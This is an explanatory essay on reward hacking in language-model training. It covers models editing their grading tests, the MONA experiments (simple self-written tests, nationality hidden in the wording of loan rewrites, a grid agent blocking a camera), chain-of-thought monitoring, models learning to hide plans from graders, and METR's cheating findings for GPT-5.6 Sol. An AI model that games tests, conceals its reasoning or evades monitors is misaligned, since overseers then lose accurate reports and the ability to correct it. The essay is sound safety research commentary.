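Corrupted training rewards would be easier to correct if developers always evaluated their models in some other way. But Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* presents using the same environment for both evaluation and training as an advantage. One startup employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber those for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to 1. If a developer uses the same writable tests for both purposes, a model that changes them will appear to improve in training and then pass its evaluation. Separate hidden tests, or a person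 who reads a sample of the solutions, would let the developer distinguish the feedback from the true reward.

### Shortcuts found in real training

Farquhar and colleagues cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) as an early demonstration of such behaviour in language models. That paper specifically investigated reward tampering, while later evidence comes from training that developers were doing anyway.

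In 2025, OpenAI described a model that was given partly written programs and told to make all their tests pass. During training, the model discovered two reward hacks that affected nearly all of its training environments. A separate monitor read the model's actions, final output and *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before acting. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

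If tasks share testing software, one flaw can corrupt a state in almost all of them, just as a broken sensor gave the house robot wrong readings in every room. Adding tasks of the same kind then adds more corrupt states.

*CoT Monitoring*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, adds what it calls anecdotal evidence that agents discovered more complex and harder-to-detect hacks as the company scaled up training. At the time, the only general remedy OpenAI could name was for people to watch for unintended behaviour, which it expected to become impractical as the models' work grew more complex.

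Reports differ on whether the problem has since become less common. Barber and Denain write that models had become better at avoiding reward hacks over the previous year. In June 2026, however, METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The two accounts cover different models and tasks, and METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

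These observations do not settle whether the models sought high scores or only repeated habits that training had reinforced. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure reward-seeking. It cites a game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both goals had earned the same rewards during training.

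### MONA and the approval of single steps

If a task requires a model to write its own tests, the developer can't just lock them away. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) studied this situation as one of three tests of MONA, short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Instead of the full return, MONA credits action a in state s only with

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, based on how much the action should help later.

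In the coding experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem. Another model scored these from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote a program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

Suppose the first step, writing tests, scores 0.9 whether the tests are varied or very simple. In the second step, the program passes 60% of the varied tests or all of the simple ones. Ordinary training adds the scores from both steps, which gives 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for varied tests and 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 for simple ones, so it favours simple tests. MONA gives the test-writing step 0.9 either way, so it doesn't reward writing simple tests to make the second step easier.

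Across ten runs of each method, Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training led to correct but overly simple tests and poor programs, with a high observed reward. MONA had a lower observed reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model tried the shortcut during training under both methods, so MONA's success wasn't due to the model never finding it. The experimenters had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, and they acknowledge that this probably affected how it explored.

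The second test used simulated loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the first step.

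Under ordinary training, the model made better decisions than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality, yet it received almost no penalties. It had learned to hint at nationality in its choice of words. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's. When the experimenters changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

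In the third test, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a grid. It earns 1 per box and loses 0.01 per step, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Pushing in one box, as intended, earns 0.9 if it takes 10 steps, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes earns 1.7 if that takes 30 steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent didn't, because its approval came from the value function of a policy that pushed in one box as intended. With less accurate approval, agents needed to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even when the approval was very noisy, some planning horizons gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

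### What MONA leaves open and what it costs

MONA does not decouple the approval from the action taken, so a MONA agent still benefits if a single action misleads the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to control its current approval, but none to control later states or rewards.

MONA's effect therefore depends on what counts as a step. If the whole attempt to repair the bill-splitting function is one step, MONA changes nothing. If each edit is a step, the overseer can judge a change to the tests when the model makes it, and the model gets no credit for that edit when the tests later pass. The overseer only has to see that the edit doesn't help with the repair and needn't recognise it as tampering. But the model can still hard-code all the answers in one edit, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the same loophole in their coding test.

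Shorter steps are easier to judge but leave less room for useful plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a program trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

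A developer also has to decide where the approval comes from. The safest source is an overseer who predicts how useful a step will be without observing what it leads to. If the overseer plays out the rest of the task and scores the result, MONA reverts to ordinary reinforcement learning. Prediction markets fall between the two. In the loan test, traders might notice that the rewritten application hinted at nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the hint without knowing it was there.

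In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the models of the time. They thought developers could still detect reward hacks and correct the reward before serious harm resulted, and expected MONA to become useful when that was no longer true. *CoT Monitoring* presents evidence of hacks that are harder to detect, which makes it less certain that developers can still catch them in time. However, the MONA experiments with language models had at most two steps, so they do not establish how much MONA would reduce performance on a long software project.

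### What the grader is allowed to read

A developer also chooses which parts of an attempt the grader receives. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one of the proposal's guidelines is that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought.

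Suppose a model can edit the tests used to grade it, and the grader subtracts 1 if the chain of thought contains a plan to do so. A model that writes down the plan and carries it out gets 1 − 1 = 0, while a model that edits the tests without writing down the plan gets 1. Training can therefore teach the model to leave out the plan and keep editing the tests. If the grader receives only the model's actions and final files, both models get the same reward, and a separate monitor can still read the plan.

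Leaving out the chain of thought removes one incentive for concealment, though a model may conceal things without that incentive. In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so it favoured mentions of nationality. The model still hinted at nationality instead of stating it, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The penalty was therefore not needed to produce the hidden signal.

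The grader also loses information that might help it recognise a hack. OpenAI's guidelines include measures to compensate for this. The Indian Express reports that they call for AI agents and people to review the training data, and for graders tuned to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Such a grader has to recognise an exploit from the model's actions, so a hack that looks like ordinary work can still earn the reward.

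Developers have sometimes given graders the chain of thought by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* draws on Anthropic's own reports about its Claude models. In one case, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. It affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error affected far fewer training episodes for Opus 4.6. In these cases, the feedback function received inputs its designers had not intended, without any interference from the models. The corruption function c does not describe this kind of fault. The 8% figure doesn't measure how much the models learned to change what they wrote.

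Faults can pass from one model to the next when developers use language models as graders. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, the company wants developers to be able to trace all later uses of a misaligned model, such as generating training data and grading. Without such records, a developer might retire a faulty model but keep rewarding its successors for answers that the faulty model had scored highly.

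METR thinks GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see partly because OpenAI did not train against the model's chain of thought. It finds this visibility reassuring, because OpenAI would probably also have noticed more serious tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade monitoring. Outside evaluators can't tell evasion from real improvement by testing a finished model, so METR argues that they need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

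### Three time horizons for one model

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluation can depend on its feedback channel. METR tried to measure the model's *50% time horizon*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the estimated time a person would need for tasks the model completes half of the time. It does not measure how long the model can keep running.

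METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task didn't allow. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
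| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the four attempts that involved cheating. The model's 50% time horizon can therefore fall below 20 hours, above it or exactly at it, depending on how the evaluator scores cheating.

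Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completed the task as instructed, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcuts hadn't been available. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would raise all three estimates.

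METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, mainly because of the long-term trend and other benchmark results shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve its post on the results before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions or tone. But because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
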